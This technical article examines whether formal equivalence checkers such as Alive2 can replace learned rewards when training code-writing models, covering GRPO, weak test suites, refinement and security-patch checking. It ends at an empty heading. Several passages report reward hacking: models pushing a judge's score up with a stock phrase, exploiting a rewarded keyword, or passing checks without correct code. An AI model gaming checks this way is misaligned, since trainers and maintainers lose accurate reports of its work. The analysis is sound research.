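# How far formal equivalence checking can replace learned rewards for code-writing AI

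## Rewards for code, and what a checker can decide

Formal equivalence checking is a family of methods for proving that two programs behave the same. The checker takes a reference program and a candidate meant to replace it, then tries to show that both give the same observable result on every allowed input. Compiler writers and chip designers have relied on such checks for decades. The checks are now also useful for language models that write code, because many of the tasks people give these models, such as tidying a function, speeding it up or moving it to another language, should not change the program's behaviour.

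The verdict of an equivalence check could be used at two points. During training, it could supply the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. After deployment, it could determine whether a code change is accepted. When running the code is impossible or takes too many resources, the usual alternative is a learned reward, which is a score from a trained or prompted model that reads the code and judges it without running or proving anything. How far proof can replace this judgement depends partly on how training uses a reward and partly on what any checker can decide.

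### How a reward trains a model

A language model samples its output, so the same prompt produces different programs on different attempts. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The trainer gives the model a task, collects several candidate programs, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularized this method, describes training its first model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 samples per question.

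The rule that turns scores into adjustments is often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older algorithm. GRPO ignores how high a reward is in absolute terms. It computes an advantage for each candidate by comparing it with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

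If one of eight candidate programs for a task is right and scores 1, and the other seven are wrong and score 0, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct program an advantage of about +2.65 and each incorrect one about −0.38. Training therefore raises the probability of the correct program sharply and lowers the probability of each of the others slightly.

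| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A group of eight failures contributes nothing to the update, because every reward equals the mean. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation in the last column is exactly the factor that scales the update from that task. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of G candidates is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task the model solves one time in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Across 215,608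 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full.

Even an accurate checker provides little training signal if it rarely accepts a program, because most groups then receive identical rewards. If the checker accepts a wrong program on a hard task where the other seven candidates fail, that program receives the full +2.65 advantage. GRPO cannot distinguish a correct reward of 1 from a mistaken one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

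### Tests, learned judges and formal checkers

Most code models learn from tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and finds that rewards based on running the code were dominant throughout, while learned preference scores grew fastest. Even in code translation, which is meant to preserve what a program does, the systems it describes use unit tests to check this. Some projects also reward textual similarity to a known solution, but the survey warns against treating similarity as evidence of correctness.

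Running code to compute a reward can slow training. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five rewards. Execution roughly doubled training time for the two models that write code left to right, and changed it little for the two that fill in a whole program by repeated refinement. It was the best reward for only one of the four, Qwen2.5-Coder. For the other three, Ouyang and colleagues prefer static checking, an analysis that takes little compute, does not run the code, and falls far short of a proof. The gains are small, though. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder gained five problems from execution, and another model gained one from static checking. All the scores come from tests, so they don't show which reward produces code that is correct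 on untested inputs.

Test-based rewards are typically weak on those inputs. The simplest such reward is 1 if the candidate's output matches the expected output on every test, and 0 otherwise. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that this reward can be trusted only if the suite is complete and its expected outputs are right. Real suites fall far short of that. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models simplify or speed up Python programs from three benchmarks, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 to 2,000 machine-generated inputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites left after they removed timeouts and compilation errors, 933 behaved differently from the original on at least one input. The benchmarks'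 own suites had passed 202 of those 933, or about 22%. Larger suites did not clearly help, since the benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed as large a share as the one with three. The models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind today's, so the number of broken rewrites is dated, but the evidence of gaps in the suites still holds. The count of 933 is also a minimum, because the generated inputs are only a longer list of tests and can miss differences too.

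How much weak tests hurt training is less settled. A weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time it turns up, so the error does not average out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short tasks twice, once with the original three or so tests per task and once with about a hundred generated ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded candidates that the larger suite would have failed and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong; many of the others reflected faults in the tests. Yet accuracy on unseen tasks differed by only 0.20 points. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a larger effect for agents that fix bugs. On 4,889 identical tasks, training with strengthened tests reached a score of 59.1 by step 200, while training with the original tests never passed 55.5 in 350 steps. The tasks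 may explain the difference. Zhang's are tiny, and the rewarded errors were ones the model already made before training. An agent working through a long bug fix probably has more ways to earn reward without fixing anything. Training length does not explain the difference, since Zhang's main runs lasted 400 steps and rewarded errors did not grow when training continued to 800.

A learned judge is either a model trained on examples of better and worse code or a general model prompted to grade. It can score fragments that do not run, and it can give partial credit where tests return only 0 or 1. *Beyond Binary* (2026) lists this denser signal as the advantage of learned reward models, and misalignment and the computation they need as the drawbacks. The judge's weakness is that its score only approximates what people want, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large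 Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out that the approximation has errors of its own. An occasional error does little harm when a person reads the score once, but thousands of training steps push the model towards whatever scores well, including code the judge wrongly rates highly. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

DeepSeek's engineers kept learned rewards out of their reasoning tasks for this reason. When they used one for general helpfulness, they recorded a run in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming contests fell. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case in which 94% of a model's outputs had become a single stock opening phrase that the judge approved. Judges differ greatly in accuracy and in how easily a model can fool them, so these cases don't establish how often such failures occur. They do show that a judge's accuracy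 on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a model is trained against it.

A formal checker analyzes a program's text and covers all inputs at once. In most work so far on rewards from formal checkers, the model writes code or proofs against a specification, a separate formal statement of what the program must guarantee. The tools include Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier), Verus (for the language Rust) and the proof assistant Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on live verdicts from Lean, and suggests finer rewards, such as one for each proof obligation discharged. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls reinforcement learning directly on program verifiers "newer and thinner" than the corresponding work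 on theorem proving.

A formal checker can fail to return a verdict when code does something it cannot represent. It can also return a correct verdict about the wrong property. For example, a code-writing model that writes its own specification can make it so weak that any program satisfies it. Checking against a reference program prevents this because that program serves as the specification, but the new code must then reproduce the reference program's bugs as well.

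### A pair of programs

Suppose both of these functions take and return an unsigned 8-bit integer, a whole number from 0 to 255 that wraps around to 0 when arithmetic goes past the top:

```
reference(x):  return (x * 2) / 2
candidate(x):  return x
```

The two programs differ at x = 128, even though the candidate looks like an obvious simplification and agrees with the reference program in tests at 0, 1, 5 and 100. Doubling 128 gives 256, which wraps to 0, so the reference program returns 0 while the candidate returns 128. A concrete input on which two programs differ is called a counterexample, and one is enough to refute equivalence. Here, every input from 128 upwards is a counterexample.

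If the candidate is changed to clear the highest of the eight bits, it returns x unchanged when x is below 128 and x − 128 when x is 128 or more. The doubling and halving produce the same results, so the two functions agree on all 256 inputs and are equivalent. If the candidate instead called a library routine to clear the bit, and the checker had neither the routine's source nor a description of it, the result would be undecided. The result would also be undecided if the checker hit its time limit. An undecided result gives no information about whether the programs differ, so treating it as equivalence or as a difference must be a deliberate choice.

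"The same observable result" also needs a definition. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,400 program pairs for testing how well language models judge equivalence, uses several. Under its definitions, graphics-processor programs may differ by rounding errors, and assembly programs need to match only in the named output registers. A looser relation called refinement lets the candidate differ from the reference program wherever the language leaves the reference program's behavior undefined.

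A checker is sound if every pair of programs it reports as equivalent is equivalent, and complete if it reports every equivalent pair as equivalent. Either property is easy to get alone. A checker that always returns "undecided" is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A test suite that takes its expected outputs from a deterministic reference program is also complete, because an equivalent program always passes, but it is unsound, as the four tests above showed. A learned judge is neither sound nor complete. Formal checkers are designed to be sound but not complete, and their refutations are easy to confirm by running both programs on the counterexample and comparing the outputs.

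### Why some questions have no answer

Better engineering can't make an equivalence checker complete because, as Li and colleagues state, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs and always finish. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

No checker can decide equivalence for every pair of functions, even when both functions always finish. Given any program P, let A(n) run P for n steps and return 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise, and let B(n) always return 0. Both functions always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A checker that could settle every such pair would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

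The construction also shows that equivalence is harder to establish than a difference. Trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a counterexample if A and B differ. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, and agreement on the inputs tried so far does not prove equivalence. A sound checker needs a proof that covers all inputs at once, and for some equivalent pairs it will not find one.

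The proof needs n to grow without limit. Real machine integers have a fixed width, so a function without loops that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and somebody with enough patience could try them all. Equivalence is therefore decidable for such code. At a billion inputs a second it would take about 585 years. Practical checkers avoid the enumeration by turning the question into a logical formula, "is there an input on which the outputs differ?", and passing it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be made true. The answer often arrives in seconds. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula of this kind, and a short function with a few multiplications can outlast any reasonable time limit. (A program with loops and a fixed amount of memory is decidable on paper too, since it has finitely many states. The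 number of states makes this useless.)

### What a good check would have to show

Unsound and incomplete checkers make different kinds of errors, which harm training to different degrees. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker by the share of correct candidates it accepts minus the share of wrong candidates it accepts. It tests this measure by randomly corrupting test verdicts while a 3-billion-parameter model trains on 10,239 Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, learning slows as the difference shrinks, stops when it reaches zero and reverses when it is negative. With the difference fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly rejecting correct code and 14.6 when they were mostly accepting wrong code, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts.

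That modestly favors checkers that err by refusing. But the experiment spread its errors at random, while a formal checker's refusals cluster on the kinds of code it handles badly. Gupta and Joshi report that when wrongful rejections cover a whole domain, learning there plateaus. Wrongful acceptances are even worse if the model can learn to trigger them at will. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded a single keyword reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

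How much of a learned reward's work a check can take over depends on two measures. The first is the share of changes it settles, by proof or by counterexample, within a stated time limit. This share has to be calculated over all incoming changes, including those the tool cannot parse, or it will reflect only the changes the tool handles well. The second is how often the check accepts wrong code, which this field calls false acceptance. It can be calculated as a share of the wrong changes or of the accepted ones. In Dristi and Dwyer's data, the test suites accepted about 22% of the wrong rewrites, which is the figure a trainer needs when worried about what a model might learn to exploit. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change that has passed needs the share of accepted rewrites that were wrong, which was about 7% if every rewrite that matched on the generated inputs also passed its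 tests.

If a checker never accepts wrong code but reaches a verdict on only one change in twenty, it can replace a learned reward for that one change, but something else has to grade the other nineteen.

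## Choosing which behaviour must stay the same

An equivalence check needs a reference program, and only some changes come with one. When a model speeds up a function, refactors it (reorganizes the code without changing what it does), translates it into another language or moves it to a different library, the old program is the reference, because it already does the right thing and the new one should do the same. A new feature has no reference program, so any formal check has to start from a written specification. For a bug fix, the old program can serve as a reference only on inputs that don't expose the bug, where it is usually right.

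### How many changes have a reference program

Many software projects tag each change with its purpose, such as "feat" for a feature, "fix", "refactor" or "perf" for performance, and researchers have used these categories to count the kinds of changes coding agents make. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) counts 33,596 pull requests (changes proposed for a maintainer's approval) that five agents submitted to popular GitHub projects up to August 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) gives the share of people's changes in each category. *Agentic Much?* (2026) classifies a random sample of 790 commits (saved changes) by Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

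| Main purpose | Reference program | Agent pull requests (Rahman and colleagues) | Human pull requests (Khosravani and Mockus) | Claude Code commits (*Agentic Much?*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | None | 43.0% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| Bug fix | Old program, in part | 24.1% | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Refactoring, performance, style | Old program | 8.4% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| Documentation, tests, builds, upkeep | Usually not needed | 24.5% | 35.9% | 23.4% |

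Classified by main purpose, roughly a tenth of agents' changes have a full reference program and about another quarter have a partial one. These figures are approximate because agents have improved a great deal since 2025 and the mix of changes depends on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus found that features made up 45% of the labelled pull requests from one agent, Devin, but only 21% of the commits it made directly, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The categories also don't include translation or library migration, which end up under refactoring or upkeep.

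A single label per change also hides a lot of refactoring. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) read 213 accepted pull requests by Claude Code and 221 by people, and allowed each to have several purposes. Refactoring was a purpose of 24.9% of the agent's pull requests and 14.9% of the people's. The agent's pull requests also had more than one purpose more often (39.9% against 12.2%). In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic detector over 14,998 agent commits in Java and found refactoring in 5,789 of them (39%). More than a third of all the refactorings were in commits whose messages did not indicate any refactoring.

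If a commit combines refactoring with a new feature, an equivalence check will report a difference whenever the feature works, so the result doesn't show whether the refactoring was safe. To check the refactoring, someone has to separate it from the rest. Asking agents to separate refactoring from bug fixes would probably have little downside. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) finds that agents mix refactoring into their fixes less often than people do, but that the mixed patches are less likely to compile and no more likely to resolve the issue.

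These shares limit what equivalence checking can do for a maintainer, who must handle whatever changes arrive. They limit training less, because a trainer can choose the tasks and could train only on optimization and translation.

A change meant to preserve behaviour may still alter it, as many of the rewrites that Dristi and Dwyer tested did. In *SemaDiff*, Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined 183 commits from seven Java projects, all containing refactoring and none announced as a bug fix, and judged that 95 changed behaviour. They had deliberately looked for commits that mixed refactoring with other changes, so this rate is not typical. The three annotators had to meet to settle 41 of the 183 cases. In 15 of those, the commit added something without changing the program's existing logic, for example by making a private method public. Whether that counts as a change in behaviour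 depends on how behaviour is defined, and a formal checker needs that definition before it starts.

### Refinement

Even for a pure optimization, equivalence can be the wrong standard. Languages such as C leave some situations undefined, meaning that the program may do anything in them. Compilers use this freedom to produce faster code, which can behave differently from the original, but only in those situations. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a correct compiler optimization by refinement.

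Their definition is for LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, which has two forms of undefined behaviour. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, allows the program to do anything at all. Deferred undefined behaviour, such as some integer overflows, produces a marker called poison. Poison spreads to every value computed from it, and turns into immediate undefined behaviour only when the program needs a real value, for example to decide which branch to take. A candidate refines a reference program if, for every input:

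- where the reference program triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the candidate may do anything;
- where the reference program returns poison, the candidate may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour;
- where the reference program returns a well-defined value, the candidate must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

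The poison case has this restriction because poison is harmless if nothing uses it, whereas a division by zero can stop the whole program.

The doubling function from the previous section shows why compilers need this. With unsigned 8-bit integers that wrap around, replacing (x * 2) / 2 with x was wrong for every input from 128 up. Suppose instead that x is a signed 8-bit integer, from −128 to 127, and that overflow produces poison. At x = 50, both versions return 50. At x = 100, the doubled value does not fit, so the reference program returns poison and the candidate may return any value, including 100. The candidate therefore refines the reference program, and a compiler can remove the multiplication and division. An equivalence checker would reject this optimization because the results differ at 100.

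Refinement also depends on which program is the reference. If the reference program is "return x" and the candidate doubles x and then halves it, the check fails because the candidate returns poison for the input 100, where the reference program returns a well-defined value. When neither program has undefined behaviour on any input, refinement and equivalence are the same.

The freedom that refinement gives a compiler can cause problems for someone replacing old code. A C function may overflow on large inputs yet return answers that other code has relied on for years. Refinement allows the candidate to return different answers for those inputs. A team that wants to keep the old answers has to define what overflow does before running the check.

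### Four things to fix before checking

Refinement covers only the inputs on which the reference program is undefined. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, which presents an assessment agent called FEAGENT, specify four more things: the allowed inputs, the observed results, the assumptions about the environment, and the treatment of time-outs and non-termination. Two programs are then equivalent if, for every allowed input x,

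observed(reference(x)) = observed(candidate(x))

with both programs running under the same assumptions and the same time-out rule. Changing any of the four can reverse the verdict.

The first choice is which inputs to allow. If x can only be between 0 and 127, the unsigned doubling function and "return x" are equivalent after all. In practice, the callers often determine this restriction. For example, a binary search and a linear search agree on whether a list contains a value if the list is sorted. If callers only pass sorted lists but the checker also allows unsorted ones, it will find a counterexample that no caller can produce. If it allows too few inputs, it will miss real differences, and with no allowed inputs, every pair of programs is equivalent. An input also includes the state that the program starts from. If one program is a translation of the other, the two may store the same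 data differently, so the checker needs a fixed rule for representing each input in both.

Whether two versions of a method are equivalent can depend on which results the checker observes. Ayub and colleagues describe an example from an Apache project, where a method named getTokenList copied an array into a new list and returned the list. A refactoring replaced this with a single call that returns a fixed-size view of the original array. The old and new lists match if the checker compares only their elements, but differ if it also observes what a caller can do with them. Adding an element to the old list worked, but adding one to the new list raises an error, and overwriting an element of the new list also changes the array inside the object. Observing too much, however, can rule out useful changes. For example, if running time counts as a result, no speed-up is equivalent to the code it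 replaces.

Whether two programs are equivalent can depend on assumptions about their environment. Suppose a reference program reads an exchange rate from a file on every call, and the candidate reads it once at start-up. The two are equivalent if nothing changes the file while the program runs. A person has to supply that assumption, because it isn't in either program's code.

Termination is easiest to see in a small example, with integers of unlimited size:

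```
reference(x):  while x != 0:  x = x - 2
               return 0
candidate(x):  return 0
```

If x is odd or negative, the reference program never reaches 0 and runs forever. The two programs are still equivalent under a rule that compares results only when both finish. If the rule counts running forever as a result, x = 1 is a counterexample, but no test can confirm it because every test has to stop at some point. At x = 1,000,000,000,000 the reference program finishes, but only after 500 billion passes through the loop. If the checker stops it after one second and records "timed out" as its result, a correct and very large speed-up looks like a change in behaviour. Recording that input as undecided avoids this mistake, but doesn't establish whether the programs agree on it.

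Kachroo and colleagues require all four choices to be fixed before the assessment, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing a disagreement. In training, the model must not be able to adjust them either. If it could choose the allowed inputs, it would earn full reward by excluding the ones on which its code fails.

### Security patches, where the old program is partly wrong

For a bug fix, someone also has to decide which inputs the old program already handles correctly. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests how well agents repair security holes, avoids this decision by using a known good fix as the reference program. An agent's patch must stop the crash on a collection of crashing inputs and pass every unit test that the official fix passes. This works for a benchmark of old bugs, but not for bugs that are still open, because they have no official fix yet.

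*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the vulnerable program itself to decide which behaviour a patch must preserve. An input is triggering if it makes that program crash or sets off a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory accesses while the program runs. All other inputs are benign. A witness is a benign input on which the old and patched programs behave differently, and Sarker and Lahiri call the search for witnesses regression-freedom checking. Finding a witness proves that the patch changed something besides the crash, but a search that finds none shows only that the two programs agreed on the inputs tried.

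This standard is close to refinement. The crashes in their study come from memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array, whose behaviour C leaves undefined. Under refinement, a patch could do anything on inputs that trigger these errors but would have to match the old program elsewhere. Refinement alone would also accept a patch that changed nothing, since every program refines itself, so the check must also require that the crash disappears.

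An example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, shows what the comparison adds. One function converts a name into a number and uses it as an array position without checking that the array is long enough. A name that converts to too large a number makes the program write outside the array. Sarker and Lahiri compare the developers' fix, which adds the missing check, with a wrong candidate that misreads the conversion routine's result. The routine returns 0 when it succeeds, but the candidate treats 0 as failure, so it rejects every name that converts successfully. This prevents the crash but also stops every valid name from reaching the array. The candidate compiles, doesn't crash on the triggering input and passes the project's own tests. Any valid name shows that it is wrong, because the old program creates a file and the candidate returns nothing.

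To measure how often the comparison helps, Sarker and Lahiri assembled 630 candidate patches for 118 vulnerabilities in 40 open-source C and C++ projects. They made 496 by introducing small errors into the developers' patches, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit. The other 134 were the developers' patches or equivalents. They then removed 245 faulty patches that still crashed, leaving 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs on benign inputs and looking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched programs with the old ones on benign inputs caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches.

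The results depended heavily on where the benign inputs came from:

| Source of evidence | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of the triggering input | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs a language model wrote from the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Inputs built from differences a model predicted for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| The same inputs, pooled across patches | 71% | 30% |
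| The model's predictions alone, with nothing run | 79% | 19% |

The last row is the neural version, which uses Claude Opus 4.6. The model reads both programs and has to describe an input, the path it takes through each program, and the resulting difference. This is a learned judge, although a more constrained one than a model that only gives a score. When Sarker and Lahiri turned its predictions into 2,898 benign inputs and ran them, the programs differed on 1,876, or 65%. Some of the other predictions may still be right, because the comparison records only the values written inside one function. Stricter rules reduce false alarms but also catch fewer wrong patches. Requiring at least 12 predicted differences removed all false alarms but caught only 16% of the wrong patches.

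The check that runs both programs catches 64% of wrong patches and flags 18% of correct ones, so it accepts about 90 wrong patches and 110 correct ones. About 45% of the patches it accepts are therefore wrong, compared with about 33% for the neural version. Both figures would be lower if a smaller share of the incoming patches were wrong. Real agents may make different mistakes from the artificial ones in this corpus. Some of the artificial mistakes may affect only the inputs that trigger the crash, for example by returning the wrong error code after blocking it, and no comparison on benign inputs can catch those.

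The false alarms reveal more about equivalence as a standard. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of them to weaknesses in the comparison, such as trouble with renamed variables. Many of the others probably reflect real changes that the developers wanted. In another OpenSC bug, the program freed a record when a status code was 0, then crashed trying to read it. When the code was negative, meaning that an earlier step had failed, the program ignored the failure and continued. The developers changed the condition from "equal to 0" to "less than 0", which stopped the crash and also made the program report those failures. Every negative status code is therefore a counterexample to equivalence, even though the patch is correct.

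The check flags this patch because it treats the old program as right wherever it did not crash. But the same faulty line can give wrong results on other inputs without crashing. A reward that penalized every difference on benign inputs would teach a model to fix the crash and preserve those wrong results. Sarker and Lahiri instead treat a witness as a reason for a developer to review the patch, starting from a concrete input. Counting only witnesses with evidence of a visible effect reduced false alarms from 18% to 13%, while the share of wrong patches caught fell only from 64% to 62%.

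In most bug fixes, no crash marks where the old program goes wrong. A program that calculates a tax incorrectly or lets the wrong user log in keeps running, so every input is benign by this definition and every correct fix has a witness. An equivalence checker can still find inputs on which the old and new programs differ, but deciding whether the behaviour on those inputs should change requires the bug report or someone who knows what the program was supposed to do.

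## Checking loop-free code with an SMT solver

Once someone has decided which inputs count and which results must match, a checker built on an SMT solver can automatically determine whether many pairs of loop-free functions are equivalent. Compiler developers built the best-known tools of this kind because compilers constantly rewrite code, and each rewrite must preserve the program's behavior.

### How translation validation began

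One way to trust a compiler is to prove once that it compiles every program correctly. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with such a proof. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) notes that these proofs take a lot of work and cover only one language and one compiler. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each output of the compiler against its input instead of proving the compiler correct. In 2000 George Necula applied the idea to GCC, a widely used compiler, using rules about arithmetic and about which pointers can refer to the same memory.

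Early validators could not follow changes to a program's branches or loops. Some later ones could, but they often needed hints from the compiler. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for LLVM that needs no hints and no changes to the compiler. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, which makes it far too large to prove correct in practice. Compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift translate programs into LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), a simple language close to assembly, which LLVM then optimizes in a series of passes. Alive2 takes a function's IR before and after a pass and either proves that the new version refines the old one or gives inputs for which it does not (Lopes and Regehr, *Alive2 Part 1*, a blog post). In the follow-up, *Alive2 Part 2*, they recall running its predecessor, Alive, on generated functions of only three instructions.

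The change does not have to come from a compiler. A companion tool, alive-tv, reads two IR files and compares every function that appears in both. A reviewer could therefore compile a reference program and a model's candidate to IR and check one against the other.

### Turning two functions into a formula

Alive2 goes through a function one instruction at a time. For each intermediate value, it builds one expression for the value itself, as a fixed-width row of bits, and another for a true-or-false flag that marks whether the value is poison. A separate flag records whether the function has triggered immediate undefined behaviour. For example, an addition that must not overflow sets its poison flag if either operand is poison or the sum does not fit. A division sets the undefined-behaviour flag if the divisor is zero or poison.

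At a branch, Alive2 encodes both sides and joins them with an if-then-else expression. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a function that returns 4a if a + a is zero, and otherwise the lowest bit of b. Leaving the flags aside, the whole function becomes one expression:

result = if a + a = 0 then 4a else (b and 1)

Alive2 then gives both functions the same inputs and has the solver search for an input on which refinement fails. It splits this search into seven smaller queries, which are easier to solve and produce clearer error messages. One query checks that the assumptions don't contradict each other, since otherwise every candidate would pass. The others look for inputs on which the candidate:

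- triggers immediate undefined behaviour and the reference program does not;
- returns and the reference program does not, or the reverse;
- returns poison, or another ill-defined value called undef, where the reference program's result is better defined;
- returns a different well-defined value;
- leaves different contents in memory.

If the solver reports that every query for a failure is unsatisfiable, no bad input exists and refinement holds. Alive2 then prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" The cautious wording is reasonable because the verdict depends on the solver, and Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3, the solver they used, that could cause wrong answers. If a query is satisfiable, the values the solver found are a counterexample. If the solver runs out of time or memory, the result is undecided.

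Where possible, Alive2 treats an instruction it does not support as a call to an unknown function that could return anything and change any memory. The pair may still pass the check. But if the solver's counterexample depends on what the unknown function does, the difference may not be real, so Alive2 lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting an error.

### The midpoint of two numbers

The following change is one that programmers often make on purpose:

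```
reference(a, b):  return (a + b) / 2
candidate(a, b):  return a + (b - a) / 2
```

Suppose a and b are unsigned 8-bit integers and all arithmetic wraps around at 256. Writing "div" for division that rounds down, the two functions become:

R(a, b) = ((a + b) mod 256) div 2

C(a, b) = (a + ((b − a) mod 256) div 2) mod 256

The query for the solver is:

find a, b from 0 to 255 such that R(a, b) ≠ C(a, b)

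The pair a = 100, b = 200 satisfies it. The sum is 300, which wraps to 44, so the reference program returns 22. The candidate computes 100 + 100/2 and returns 150. The programs are therefore not equivalent. The true midpoint is 150, so the bug is in the reference program. The two programs disagree on exactly half of the 65,536 possible pairs, always by 128.

Now suppose that overflow in the original addition is undefined and produces poison. The candidate may return anything on those inputs, so the query excludes them:

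find a, b such that a + b ≤ 255 and R(a, b) ≠ C(a, b)

Here a + b is the ordinary sum, which the solver can compute with a ninth bit. The pair 100 and 200 is no longer a counterexample, but a = 3, b = 1 is. The reference program returns 2. The candidate computes b − a as −2, which wraps to 254, then halves that to 127 and adds 3 to get 130.

The candidate only makes sense when a is at most b, as it is when the two numbers mark the ends of a range. Adding that condition gives:

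find a, b such that a + b ≤ 255 and a ≤ b and R(a, b) ≠ C(a, b)

This query is unsatisfiable. With both conditions in place, nothing in either function wraps, and

a + (b − a) div 2 = (2a + b − a) div 2 = (a + b) div 2

The candidate never produces poison or triggers undefined behaviour, so the other queries find no counterexample either, and refinement holds. Both conditions are necessary. If a is at most b but overflow wraps, a = 100 and b = 200 is a counterexample again.

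In LLVM, an "assume" instruction in the reference program expresses the precondition a ≤ b. Inputs that violate it cause immediate undefined behaviour, so refinement already allows the candidate to do anything on those inputs.

### Why multiplication and division are costly

To avoid trying every input, SMT solvers use a method called bit-blasting. The solver replaces each arithmetic operation with a circuit of logic gates and gives the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula of "and", "or" and "not" true. In addition, for instance, each bit of the sum depends on one bit from each number and a carry:

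sum bit i = a_i xor b_i xor carry_i

carry_(i+1) = true if at least two of a_i, b_i and carry_i are true

A 32-bit addition takes 32 copies of this small circuit. Dividing an unsigned number by 2 takes no gates, because it only moves each bit one place down. The midpoint functions contain only these two operations, so they are easy for a solver at any common width.

A circuit that multiplies two unknown numbers works like long multiplication on paper, with a row of one-bit products for each bit of the multiplier. If the result keeps only as many bits as the inputs, the circuit needs 36 one-bit products at 8 bits, 528 at 32 bits and 2,080 at 64 bits, plus the additions that combine the rows. A division circuit can follow long division, with a comparison and a possible subtraction for each bit of the answer, and each step depends on the one before.

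The size of these circuits is only part of the problem. As Liao and colleagues point out, turning arithmetic into gates also hides its algebraic structure. They give this fact about unsigned 32-bit integers, where y is not zero and division rounds down:

(x / y) * y ≤ x

The proof takes one line. Dividing x by y and multiplying back gives x minus the remainder, and the remainder is never negative. For the solver, the task is:

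find x, y such that y ≠ 0 and (x / y) * y > x

There is no such pair, but Alive2 had not established this when its time ran out after two hours. The solver has a division circuit feeding a multiplication circuit, and nothing in the gates states that the second operation nearly undoes the first. It has to rule out combinations of 64 input bits by making partial guesses and learning from contradictions. (A language model that wrote a proof for the Lean proof assistant settled the same case in under six minutes.)

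Liao and colleagues also ran Alive2 on 60 loop-free LLVM changes with fixed widths, half of them correct. It proved 20 of the 30 correct changes within two hours each. They had chosen 15 of those 30 for being hard to prove in ten seconds, so this rate isn't typical. Alive2 proved each of the other 15 in less than a second, but only five of the hard ones. It refuted 29 of the 30 incorrect changes, half of them in about a tenth of a second or less. Ten of the 11 undecided changes in this sample were correct, so scoring time-outs as failures would mostly have penalized correct code.

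### Memory and pointers

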